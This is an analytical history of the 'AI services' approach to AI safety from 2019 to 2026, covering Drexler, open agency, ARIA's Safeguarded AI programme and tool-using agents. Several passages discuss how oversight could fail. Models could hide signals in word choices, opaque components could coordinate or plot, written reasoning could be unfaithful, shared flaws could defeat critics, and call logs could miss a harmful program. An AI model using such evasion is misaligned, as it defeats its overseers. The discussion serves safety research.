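- A collection of services can match a unified agent across a wide range of tasks at a similar cost. This needs the full comparison with a matched budget.
- A component with access to an outside ability will not develop its own. Researchers could train one network with the outside service and one without it, remove the service, and see what each can still do.
- The pattern of services that a system calls on reveals what it is up to. Testers could mix harmful jobs with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.
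- Unwanted behaviour that arises between stable services is easier to prevent than misbehaviour by a self-modifying agent. A test would need a working example of both, and somebody would have to contain the agent.

Some of these tests are much harder than others. The two-network test needs no general agent, marketplace or large budget, and researchers could have run a small version in 2019.

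## 2022 to 2023: Foundation models and Drexler's own reassessment

In February 2019, a month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word in text from the web. Over the next four years, larger models of this kind learned to do many of the jobs that Drexler had pictured separate services doing. One model could translate a contract, summarize it and write a program to file it. Developers could improve a model's results on a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means briefly continuing its training on examples of that task. By 2023, a common way to build an AI service was to adapt an expensive foundation model for a small fraction of what it had cost to train.

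Drexler had not expected broad ability to arrive in this way. In 2023, both Drexler and Matthew Barnett, who studied AI forecasting, reconsidered Drexler's model with that in mind.

### The cost of a thousand tasks

Barnett still agreed with many parts of CAIS, perhaps even its core, but he objected to the impression it gave of how automation would spread. He took it to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computation as the task required. They would automate tasks in order of cost, starting with the cheapest to automate, and this slow automation would eventually speed up AI research itself. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have intended this reading.

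Training from scratch made sense when budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018. Barnett thought it extremely wasteful once adequate performance took something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He made the point with invented figures. Suppose that automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion. Suppose, alternatively, that developers can build a general model for $999 billion and then adapt it to any task for another $1 billion. For N tasks, the totals are

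separate models: N × $1 trillion
shared model: $999 billion + N × $1 billion.

For a single task, the two approaches cost the same. For 1,000 tasks, separate models cost $1,000 trillion, while the shared model and all its adaptations cost $1.999 trillion, about one five-hundredth as much.

The shared model also changes the timing of automation. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on automation, training separately for each task would automate one task a year for 1,000 years. With the shared model, they would automate one task in the first year and all 1,000 by the end of the second. Barnett concluded that, contrary to Robin Hanson's prediction, automation might come all at once, even if no single agent ever took over the world.

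These results depend on cheap adaptation. As N grows, the ratio between the two totals approaches the cost of training one model separately divided by the cost of adapting the shared one. Adaptation is cheap for work with text, but driving and stacking boxes, two of Barnett's examples, also need sensors, machinery and safety tests, which a language model doesn't provide. Barnett also accepted that generality comes in degrees, since each GPT model had been somewhat more general than the last. He guessed that developers would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation to get from a model that could automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate almost everything people do. He expected a fast takeoff only if the true figure was near the bottom of that range.

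In 2019 a LessWrong member had suggested large economies of scope as a possible test of CAIS. Barnett's example has a very large one, since two tasks cost $1.001 trillion together and $2 trillion separately. The example also supports Ngo's argument that if many services need the same abilities, developers should build those abilities once. But Drexler had always allowed services to share components, and a foundation model can be such a component. Barnett's argument is therefore a stronger objection to separately trained specialists than to bounded services.

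Barnett still expected some specialization, because general models cost more to run. A company might fine-tune a model for translation and then compress it as far as quality allowed, whereas a model that replaced a chief executive would need to stay very general. But he expected only a few firms to sell the best foundation models, because training one is so expensive and a firm with a hundredth of the leader's computation would have almost no market. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of a later post, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, economic concentration is among the questions Drexler leaves underexplored.

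If most AI systems descend from a few base models, they may also inherit the same flaws. This is awkward for CAIS, which relies on AI systems that differ enough to check one another. Suppose k critics examine a plan. Each has a probability p of missing a danger for reasons of its own, and there is a probability s that a flaw in the common base model makes them all miss it. The danger gets past every critic with probability

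s + (1 − s)pᵏ.

If each of five critics has a 10% chance (p) of missing a danger and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss about one danger in 100,000. If there is also just a 1% chance (s) that they all miss it together, the figure rises to about one in 100, and adding more critics hardly helps. Barnett thought a few centralized developers would be easier to control, which might loosely offset this added risk.

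Barnett didn't blame Drexler for missing all this, since researchers had only just popularized fine-tuning language models when the report appeared. He also credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems when others imagined only one. He thought CAIS needed an update, but that its core might well survive.

### Drexler's review of his own report

Drexler went through his report chapter by chapter, adding comments on what language models had changed. He judged that the abstract model fitted the AI of 2023 quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

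Drexler had good reason to keep several of his claims. In 2019 he had proposed training models of what people approve of, and language models were now rough versions of these. Any AI system that consulted one would find that people do not want it to turn the world into paperclips. He had also argued that learning is separable from acting, and language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it. Developers were using AI to generate training data and give feedback on other models' answers, so AI was helping to improve AI without any system rewriting itself.

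Drexler had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a set of specialists. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing how one system could have very broad functions, but he did not explain what would have been decisive.

Drexler also conceded that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. Only the first point was new, since in 2019 he had already expected people to build agents unless somebody prevented it. It strengthens Wei Dai's objection to "unopposed preparation", because the easier agents are to build, the less time there will be to prepare for them. Drexler left twelve chapters out of his review, including the one on unopposed preparation, as either outside its focus or too broad to summarize, so readers did not learn whether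 he still believed in the plan.

Drexler was also less comfortable about goals. He thought that a language model has no goals of its own by default, but that it can imitate people of every kind and, with the wrong prompt, can play an AI system that plans to conquer the world. He added that playing such a system amounts to becoming one. An AI could therefore behave like the agents he had argued against even if nobody had trained it to maximize anything.

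The biggest change was in what counts as a service. Drexler admitted that he had envisioned "specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can fit one model to many narrow roles with prompts and a little extra training. A service thus became a role that a model plays. This fairly extends his earlier advice to focus on services rather than implementations, but it weakens one of his safeguards. He had pointed out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, and a general model used as a translator still contains the other information it learned.

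Drexler had said in 2019 that very broad abilities from end-to-end training would count against his view, and something close to this had happened by 2023. Developers had trained single networks to predict text, and the networks had picked up a wide range of abilities that nobody had designed as separate parts. A defender could reply that nobody wants predicted text as a final result, and that developers go on to add task-specific training, outside software and sometimes other models. Drexler did argue that practical systems increasingly combined different models and tools, but he did not return to his own test. On end-to-end reinforcement learning, he said only that it had benefited from general pre-training and that the resulting systems remained specialized in practice.

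A weakness of the abstract model is that it fits almost any outcome. If separate specialist systems had come to dominate the industry, Drexler could have claimed a success. General models came to dominate it instead, but he could still count each of their uses as a service. Their dominance is therefore poor evidence for his theory.

His forecasts for the following years are also hard to check. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models and become the functional equivalents of aligned general agents. They would differ from such agents in how developers built them, which would make them easier for people to direct, monitor and correct. Observing only such a system's behavior would therefore not show whether Drexler was right. Someone would have to examine how it was built, or try to correct both it and a unified agent and compare the results.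 One forecast is easier to check. He thought the best general-purpose language systems would very likely use several models even for language tasks.

### Open agency

In February 2023, a few months before his review, Drexler published a successor to CAIS for the age of language models. His open agency model divides a large task among separate roles under human direction. People describe a goal, with a budget and other constraints, in a prompt to several generative models, which produce many different plans. Other models criticize and compare the plans and help people choose one. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while further models monitor the results and suggest revisions.

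Drexler meant this for work like building a factory or developing a drug, which needs many skills over a long period. For driving a car or playing a board game, he thought a single agent might be efficient and harmless. He noted that people already use AI this way when, for example, they ask for several travel plans, pick one and let the software make the reservations, and he claimed that the same approach would work for larger tasks.

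Drexler expected the arrangement to ease several classic safety problems. A unified agent may resist changes to its goal, but a planning model gets its goal from the latest prompt and has no goal of its own to defend. A unified agent can also keep its plans hidden, whereas an open agency must pass plans between components, so people can usually read them and critics can reject poorly explained ones. Drexler based this partly on the observation that language models did not pursue goals, which was truer of the models of early 2023 than of the agents developers later built from them.

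Drexler warned that the model describes roles, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Very capable general models could fill any or all of the roles. This is a way out of Ngo's dilemma, because Drexler no longer needed weak components and instead expected safety to come from how people arranged the components. Safety then depends heavily on whether the critics are really independent. He suggested making models differ through training and prompts, which helps only if those differences affect the flaw they share.

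In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler wrote that interest in composite systems, especially open agency, was growing. Nate Soares remained unconvinced. He expected that anyone who split AI into services would either fail to capture the heart of intelligence or put so much general intelligence into one part that the whole alignment problem reappeared there.

Open agency is much easier to build than CAIS because it has a handful of stable roles and does not need a catalogue of millions of services or a service that creates new ones. Since one model can fill every role, an experimenter could give the same model and budget to an open agency and to a unified agent. Any difference in the results would then come from how the two systems are organized. The experiment would remove the difficulty of finding equally capable components, but it could not show that services are comprehensive.

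Peter Hroššo sketched a stricter design on LessWrong in March 2023. He proposed banning language models larger than the biggest of the time and instead training human-level specialists that would talk to one another in ordinary language. Together they might become superhuman, but people could read their messages and intervene. A commenter pointed out that models may not use words as people do, and could hide messages in innocent text. Hroššo answered that a hidden message must be much shorter than the text that carries it. For instance, if the writer can choose between two synonyms for each of 100 words, the text can hide 100 bits, or about twelve letters, which is too little for a detailed plan but enough for a signal to start one. He also thought that a computer-science specialist could not easily teach the technique to specialists in chemistry or biology. Peter McCluskey was also concerned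 that capped models might be harder to interpret, because they would have to pack more concepts into the same space.

One commenter on Hroššo's sketch planned to build a much simpler open agency than the one the researcher davidad was working on. There is no sign that this system appeared, although a small project could have gone unnoticed.

### The price of readable plans

Joe Carlsmith, who had argued in 2022 that a system of services can itself be an agent, later found a more limited use for open agency. Carlsmith's essay on giving AI systems safe motivations treats it as one of three routes to transparency. The first is to learn to interpret neural networks, and the second is to replace them with a technology that people understand from the start. The third, open agency, is to build a more transparent agent out of networks that remain opaque. Drexler's proposal is one version of this,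 but the most prominent version is simpler and relies on reading the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem.

Carlsmith compares an open agency to a corporation. A corporation is a kind of agent because it makes and carries out plans, but outsiders can follow its thinking by reading its memos, which they cannot do with a brain. This works only if the memos are faithful, meaning that they give the corporation's real reasons for acting. Researchers already knew that models' written reasoning was often unfaithful. Carlsmith also doubts that a superintelligent system could do all its important thinking in concepts that people understand.

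The opaque components might also have aims of their own. They could coordinate through hidden messages or a shared memory, or without communicating, by each predicting what the others would do. Developers could respond by using only components too weak to plot. Carlsmith suggests that people might be fairly confident that a corporation staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4 would not plot. With stronger components, developers could paraphrase every message to destroy hidden content, or alter the written reasoning and check that the behaviour changes to match.

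Carlsmith expects open agency to come eventually with a significant "tax". Developers could probably reach the same ability sooner and more cheaply if they trained the whole system end to end and let its parts share an opaque memory. The tax would rise as more of the essential thinking had to take place in readable form. If C(open) and C(integrated) are the costs of doing the same work equally well in the two ways, the tax is

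C(open) / C(integrated) − 1.

Shah had made much the same prediction in 2019, and Drexler had denied that separate services must be less efficient. A comparison at the same standard of quality would measure any loss of efficiency directly. Carlsmith doesn't estimate the loss.

He does lower the standard that open agency has to meet. Customers may pay extra for systems they can understand and steer, even if they aren't thinking about catastrophe. And if people could get only occasional, very expensive work from an AI system they trusted, they could use it to make other systems safe. A composed system that cost ten times as much as an agent would fail as a general replacement for agents, but it might still be worth having for safety work.

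### davidad's architecture

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed a far more ambitious plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, online by December 2022. He wanted to build a system powerful enough to end the period in which advanced AI could suddenly destroy humanity. The design keeps learning about the world and what people want separate from planning, and planning separate from acting. As evidence that separation can work, davidad cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and then plans with it. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

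Several of the components are explicitly called AI services. "Modellers" would help scientists write a formal model of the world, and "elicitors" would help people express what they want in the language of that model. A planner would search for policies (rules for what to do in each situation), and a verified simulator would look for ways they could go wrong. Another component would look for a fair compromise between stakeholders, who would review the chosen policy before anyone used it. In operation, a top-level policy would delegate detailed work to other policies with very short time limits.

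The design differs most from Drexler's in requiring proof. Because nobody knows the exact probabilities of events in the world, davidad would use a whole set 𝒞 of probability models that are compatible with the evidence. A policy π passes only if

max over P in 𝒞 of P(harm | π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable risk. For example, if engineers know only that a power line fails between one and three times in a thousand, the policy must be safe enough at every rate in between. AI may help to find the proof, but a small, trusted program checks it, so a deceptive AI could slow the search without making a false proof pass.

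This partly addresses the problem of inherited flaws, because a proof checker is not derived from any foundation model. But the people and models that write the specification can still make mistakes, and a correct proof does not protect against those.

The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- People can build a model of the world that is accurate enough for the purpose and that they understand as well as they understand existing science.
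- They can define a set of features of the future such that keeping them all close to zero makes humanity's survival very likely.
- Software will be able to prove that a policy meets these standards, and soon enough for developers to adopt the method.
- Developers can limit the period over which the system optimizes, so that it does not lock the world into one state.

davidad was most confident about the limit on time, which he thought might be some number of decades for the top-level policy. In the terms used earlier for Dai's planner, this is a bound on H, the period over which a plan's consequences count, but a very loose one. The real protection would have to come from the specifications and proofs. He also argued that if any hypothesis was false, people would find out before they used the system, and the plan would flop without causing a catastrophe.

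Commenters found davidad's plan too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than ours, and he agreed. Another commenter thought that if the method worked at all, it should work in a small example, which davidad reportedly had on his list of things to demonstrate. When someone objected that one part would contain enough general intelligence to be dangerous, he answered that this part was the planner, and that specifications and proofs would direct it. Posts that link to his include a May 2023 roadmap for a collaborative prototype and a December 2023 post on a "Gaia Network" as a step-by-step route to the architecture, though neither title mentions a finished system.

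### What ARIA built

The plan soon received public funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research, made davidad a programme director. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding. In March 2024 he noted that Safeguarded AI had largely superseded his earlier draft, although he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

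ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced that it aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes the gatekeeper as a formal model of an application area, safety specifications, and several machine-learning components that propose policies and generate guarantees. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate a scalable proof of concept in one field by the programme's end, perhaps balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. This system would have combined components with separate roles, inspectable specifications and a definite measure of safety, making it closer to a reference implementation than anything else in the public record.

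ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine-learning components. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, but it never started. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, davidad said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have found no application worth funding. He agreed when a colleague suggested stopping.

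This is Barnett's argument applied to a real funding decision. Once general models improve quickly enough, a funder has little reason to pay for specialized ones. That reasoning is sound for the components, but the cancelled team was also supposed to assemble them into a working gatekeeper, which general models don't do by themselves.

Work on applications changed direction as well. In 2025 ARIA had funded nine teams to prepare for tests in particular fields. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team's plan to develop safety specifications, test problems and software for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators had not adopted such methods because nobody could guarantee their safety. Another team planned to evaluate automated business processes against safety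 benchmarks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, these projects could finish, but ARIA dropped the planned second round and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA had based its original plan on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it later considered falsified.

davidad became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded him. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, gave another reason for the change. The original hope was that governments and companies would agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme would now build tools with which large numbers of AI agents could write and check formal proofs, and use them to protect important software and infrastructure.

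| Part of the programme | Purpose | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Languages for models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects, of which 15 were active and 7 closed in August |
| Software and interfaces | Tools for storing, checking and reviewing formal work | Funded and under way |
| Machine learning | AI components for the gatekeeper | Cancelled |
| Early applications | Preparing tests in fields such as power grids | Nine teams funded, no second round |
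| Cybersecurity | Important software with machine-checked security proofs | Successful teams not yet announced |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects says their intended result is a definition of the languages about as long as a dissertation. One early application team, studying drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the business and built mathematical models of their processes. These are useful preparations, but ARIA has not published a working gatekeeper, and the programme ends in 2027.

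The cybersecurity work may come closer to an experiment. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann announced £20 million for teams that use AI to write software and prove it secure. She gave the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took people about 27 years of labour to verify, for 9,300 lines of code. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and independent testers will attack the results of each cycle. In early December 2026, ARIA still planned to announce the first successful teams in the coming months, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Applicants in a later round were due to hear the outcome on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing.

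The attacks will measure how secure the finished software is, but not whether dividing the work among separate AI roles made any difference. To test that, a team would have to give a unified agent the same model, time and budget, ask it for the same software, and send both versions to the testers without saying which was which. ARIA does not ask for this comparison in the published descriptions of its calls.

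## 2023 to 2026: Whether tool-using language models are AI services

While ARIA was planning its gatekeeper, software companies were connecting language models to search engines, databases, other programs and one another. By 2026 a person could ask one of these systems for a market study or a piece of software, and it would divide up the work, call on outside services and return a result. This looks a lot like Drexler's collection of services, but also like the agent Gwern had described, which decides for itself when to consult outside software.

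### How a language model uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't search the web or open a file by itself. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, does these things for it. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The model can then write an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. If the model writes a tool call, the harness checks the user's permissions, runs the tool, and runs the model again with the result added to its input.

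Let cₜ be the text in front of the model at step t, M the model, and oₜ whatever the tool returns. Each turn of the loop is

aₜ = M(cₜ)
cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ.

The loop ends when aₜ is an answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. M stays the same and only the text grows, yet the system can detect a mistake and try something else. Shah had pointed out in 2019 that a system with fixed parameters could still plan if it had an external memory to work in.

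At first developers wrote a separate connector for each pair of application and tool, so connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could take 1,000 connectors. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that requires only one connector for each application and one for each tool, or 110 in this example. The owner of a tool runs a small server that can list its tools and run one on request, and any harness that follows the protocol can offer those tools to its model.

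Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, lets agents send tasks to other agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills. When a client agent sends a task, the receiving agent reports that it is working, needs more information, has finished or has failed. The client sees these messages and the final result, but not how the other agent works internally. Such a task has a client, a deliverable and an end, which makes it very close to what Drexler meant by a service.

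The protocols spread quickly. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within about six months. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers when it handed the protocol over to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software, in December 2025. Google had transferred Agent2Agent to the same foundation that June, with support from more than 100 companies. But a public server may have hardly any users, and a company can support a protocol without letting another company's agents do its work. The share of tasks that pass between agents from different developers would be better evidence of whether Drexler's picture has come true.

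MCP by itself is weak evidence for Drexler's view, because a unified agent would also benefit from convenient access to databases and calendars. Agent2Agent is somewhat better evidence. Its designers expected many agents with different owners to delegate tasks to one another. Drexler expected this too, but a theorist who imagined one dominant agent would have had little reason to predict it.

### From HuggingGPT to subagents

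The early system closest to Drexler's matching of tasks to services was HuggingGPT, which Yongliang Shen and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia published in spring 2023. Its orchestrator was ChatGPT, and its services were models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user supplied a photograph of a boy and asked for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose and a spoken description of the new picture. ChatGPT divided the request into four steps: find the boy's pose, generate an image from the pose, describe the image in words, and turn the words into speech. A different specialist model carried out each step, and ChatGPT wrote up the results for the user.

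HuggingGPT matched tasks to models crudely. It kept only the models for the right type of task, ranked them by number of downloads as a proxy for suitability, and put the descriptions of the top few into ChatGPT's prompt so that ChatGPT could choose one. Drexler had wanted matching to use a trained vector space in which distance predicted how well a service would do a task. HuggingGPT also could not fill gaps in its catalogue. Still, its services were bounded and specialized, and developers who had never heard of the project had built them separately. Few later systems fit the 2019 report so well on those points.

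General models soon replaced specialist models for most tasks. Once the orchestrator could describe a photograph itself, there was little reason to call a separate captioning model. Developers also began training models to make tool calls, whereas HuggingGPT had relied on careful prompting. The tools that remained outside the model were mostly ordinary software, such as databases, calendars, search engines and programs that run code. For subtasks that require intelligence, an orchestrator often starts another copy of a general model with its own instructions, which engineers call a subagent.

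The matching problem has returned in a different form, because every tool description takes up room in the text the model reads. In November 2025 Anthropic gave an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens (pieces of words) before the user had typed anything. Its solution was a search tool that lets the model find and load only the descriptions it needs. This is a simple form of Drexler's lookup, although it searches by description rather than by past performance on similar tasks.

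Ngo and Barnett, who had expected developers to build shared abilities once, predicted this history better than Drexler did.

### One financial report, part by part

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a financial analysis to show how agents can share a job. Suppose an investor asks whether a manufacturer's business is improving. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to search for company filings and market news. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D receives the figures and the news, then writes and runs a short program to work out the trend. A combines the results into a summary. In a typical system of this kind, B, C and D each run their own loop of tool calls, start with only the text A gives them, and return text or a file.

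The paper says that no single agent in this group could have produced the analysis. This is true because each has different tools. If all four are copies of one model, as the paper allows, one copy with all the tools could take the same steps in order. Dividing the work would still let subagents work at the same time and spare A from holding every page of every filing. But the agents would differ in the work they do and not in their competence, a distinction Drexler had drawn in 2023.

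| Criterion | Search engine or database | Subagent (B, C or D) | Orchestrator (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes, one query at a time | Usually, through its instructions and budget | Yes for this request, not for a standing assignment |
| Separate development | Yes | Often no: a copy of a general model | A general model |
| Specialization | Yes | Through instructions and tools | Little |
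| Visible channels | The harness can log every call | The harness can log every message | Its messages are visible, its internal processing is not |
| Human choice of goals | Goals come from the agent that calls it | Goals come from A | The investor sets the main goal, A sets the rest |

The investor's request ends when the summary arrives, so here even A meets Shah's definition of a service. But the investor could easily make the request open-ended by telling A to keep watching the company and sell the shares if its prospects got worse. *Agentic Services Computing* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey by specialists in software service engineering, describes agents that keep long-term memories and start work without a new request when an authorized event occurs. It contrasts them with traditional services, which perform a predefined operation when another program calls them.

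According to the survey by Deng and colleagues, an agent becomes manageable as a service only when developers add a stable identity, a statement of what it can do, permissions, records of its actions, and points where people can intervene. Drexler thought developers were already making bounded systems and would need extra effort to build an open-ended agent, whereas the survey starts with the agent and treats the bounds as extra engineering.

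Most requests to current agents are for tasks with a definite end. This slightly supports Drexler's view, since many safety researchers had expected the economically important systems to pursue open-ended goals. But the tasks may be short partly because agents could not handle longer ones. If customers assign longer tasks as agents improve, this evidence will weaken.

The search engine and the filings database are the clearest cases of separate development, but they matter least to the dispute. Other companies built them, often before language models existed, and a unified agent would use them just as a human analyst does. The dispute is about who built the parts that do the reasoning. In HuggingGPT these came from many developers, whereas a single company may supply A, B, C and D together.

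Specialization has similarly moved from training to instructions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the software around a model often contains knowledge of a particular field and makes the model follow that field's way of reasoning, sometimes at the expense of other tasks. This can make the model a specialist in practice. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Co-Scientist, its assistant for researchers, as a coalition of specialized agents that propose, evaluate and refine hypotheses. A developer can create a specialist like this by writing a page of instructions and change its specialty by rewriting the page, but specialists built on the same model all share its knowledge.

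This limits what Drexler can get from visible channels. A person can read the brief that A sent to B and the figures that C sent back. If C mistook thousands for millions, the wrong number is in the log. A can also withhold details of the job, such as the investor's name, so that D can't reveal them, but A can't withhold what D learned in training.

Another of Drexler's safeguards, monitoring which services a system calls, has become less informative because one very general tool has replaced many narrow ones, just as one general model has replaced many narrow models. D's only tool runs programs, and a program can do almost anything. The log will show the same kind of call whether D is calculating a growth rate or attacking a bank, so the monitor has to read and understand the code.

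The human choice of goals is better preserved, at least at the top. The investor decides what to ask, and A decides what everybody else should do. Tomašev and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which a network of agents sets the objectives and people do narrow jobs for it, such as tasks that need a pair of hands. They would still count this as a general intelligence, in a weaker sense. Such a network would include many bounded services, some of them human, but nobody would want to call it a success for Drexler's recommendation.

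Google's products show how widely one system can be used across these roles. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick says that the harness of Antigravity, Google's coding product, will also power agents in Search, the Gemini app and Google's cloud services. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Google's main product ambition is a unified agent that lets people use services such as Gmail. "Unified" describes what the customer sees, and Drexler also expected a single seamless interface in front of many services. The product could therefore support either forecast, depending on what is behind the interface.

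### The service that creates services

Today's agents routinely create new services on a small scale. An agent that writes instructions for a subagent creates a new role, and a coding agent can write a program, test it and use it as a tool for the rest of the job. Neither requires training, so both take far fewer resources than the development work Drexler imagined, but they can only recombine the abilities of an existing model and the software around it.

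Drexler's larger claim was that AI would come to do AI research, and there is much more evidence on this from 2026. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about the laboratory's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A person still had to steer or contribute to the other 88% or so. People also reviewed every change before release and remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

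The two main figures are compatible because they measure different things. For example, AI may write every line of a change while an engineer decides what the change should do and corrects it twice. The 88% is also a poor measure of people's share of the time, which limits the speed-up in Gwern's argument, because a two-minute correction counts toward the 88% just as a week of hard work does.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. The assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior leaders and specialists and on an internal index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% in the rate was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more investment and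 computing power.

Google's leaders have since given different accounts. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, says that AI now deeply influences every part of the code Google touches (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*), but that the company is "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that at the end of November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with its recent leap in capabilities. He may have been referring to newer models than those in the October report, but the report includes measurements, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers.

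AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, is a good example of a service that helps build AI. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The task has a definite measure of success and a natural stopping point. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report, says that AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the training time by about 1%.

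These two numbers show why success on a narrow task may not do much for the whole. If the routine takes up a share q of the training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

q × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19q.

A saving of 1% implies that q is only about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of the routine would have saved only about 5%. To accelerate research as a whole, AI has to improve many such parts, or the few that take most of the time.

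OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for separate parts of the company's research. The estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the work of launching them and 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. In October, the median researcher used agent time worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

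This uneven progress fits Drexler's account of AI taking over research piece by piece, and it did not require any system at OpenAI or Google to rewrite itself. But his expectation that *different* systems would take over the pieces has not held up. General coding agents work across many of these tasks, so the previous model does much of the work of improving the next one. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has said that researchers and the model work together on the next version. This is closer to what Good and Bostrom described than a field of separate tools would be.

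Agents have done worse when they had to carry out a whole project. David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In October, Owen and Bye (2026) reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. These early results compare the agents with a single human innovation, so they don't show how AI would do on an average research project.

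The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company with deep access and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the change. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the process down. Google's 30% increase would be at the bottom of METR's range, but Google and METR measured different things, and Google and Anthropic may be accelerating at different rates. Drexler and his critics all expected AI to accelerate AI research, so the speed of progress doesn't help to choose between them.

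### A services economy, or agents with tools

Some researchers think the world Drexler described is still coming. Tomašev and colleagues cite his report as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but aren't generally intelligent individually. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, or splits it up. The network might become generally intelligent gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better orchestrator.

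Their economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses pick a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialized agents, and progress consists largely of finding better ways to assign tasks among them. They also note that these agents can exchange information faster than people can, and that an orchestrator can deal with each agent without layers of managers.

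Tomašev and colleagues do less than Drexler did to explain why the network would be safer. They consider the patchwork a risk because it may become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, and because responsibility is hard to trace among so many agents. They propose keeping agent markets inside controlled environments, with rules for transactions, reputations, audits and human checks on actions that affect the outside world. They expect that safety will have to be built deliberately, whereas Drexler hoped it would come largely from the ordinary way of building services.

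One of their premises is already weaker. They wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human skills, and that most could not finish software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026 the best agents often completed software tasks that take a person a day or more. As single agents become able to do more, a patchwork can add less, except by saving money.

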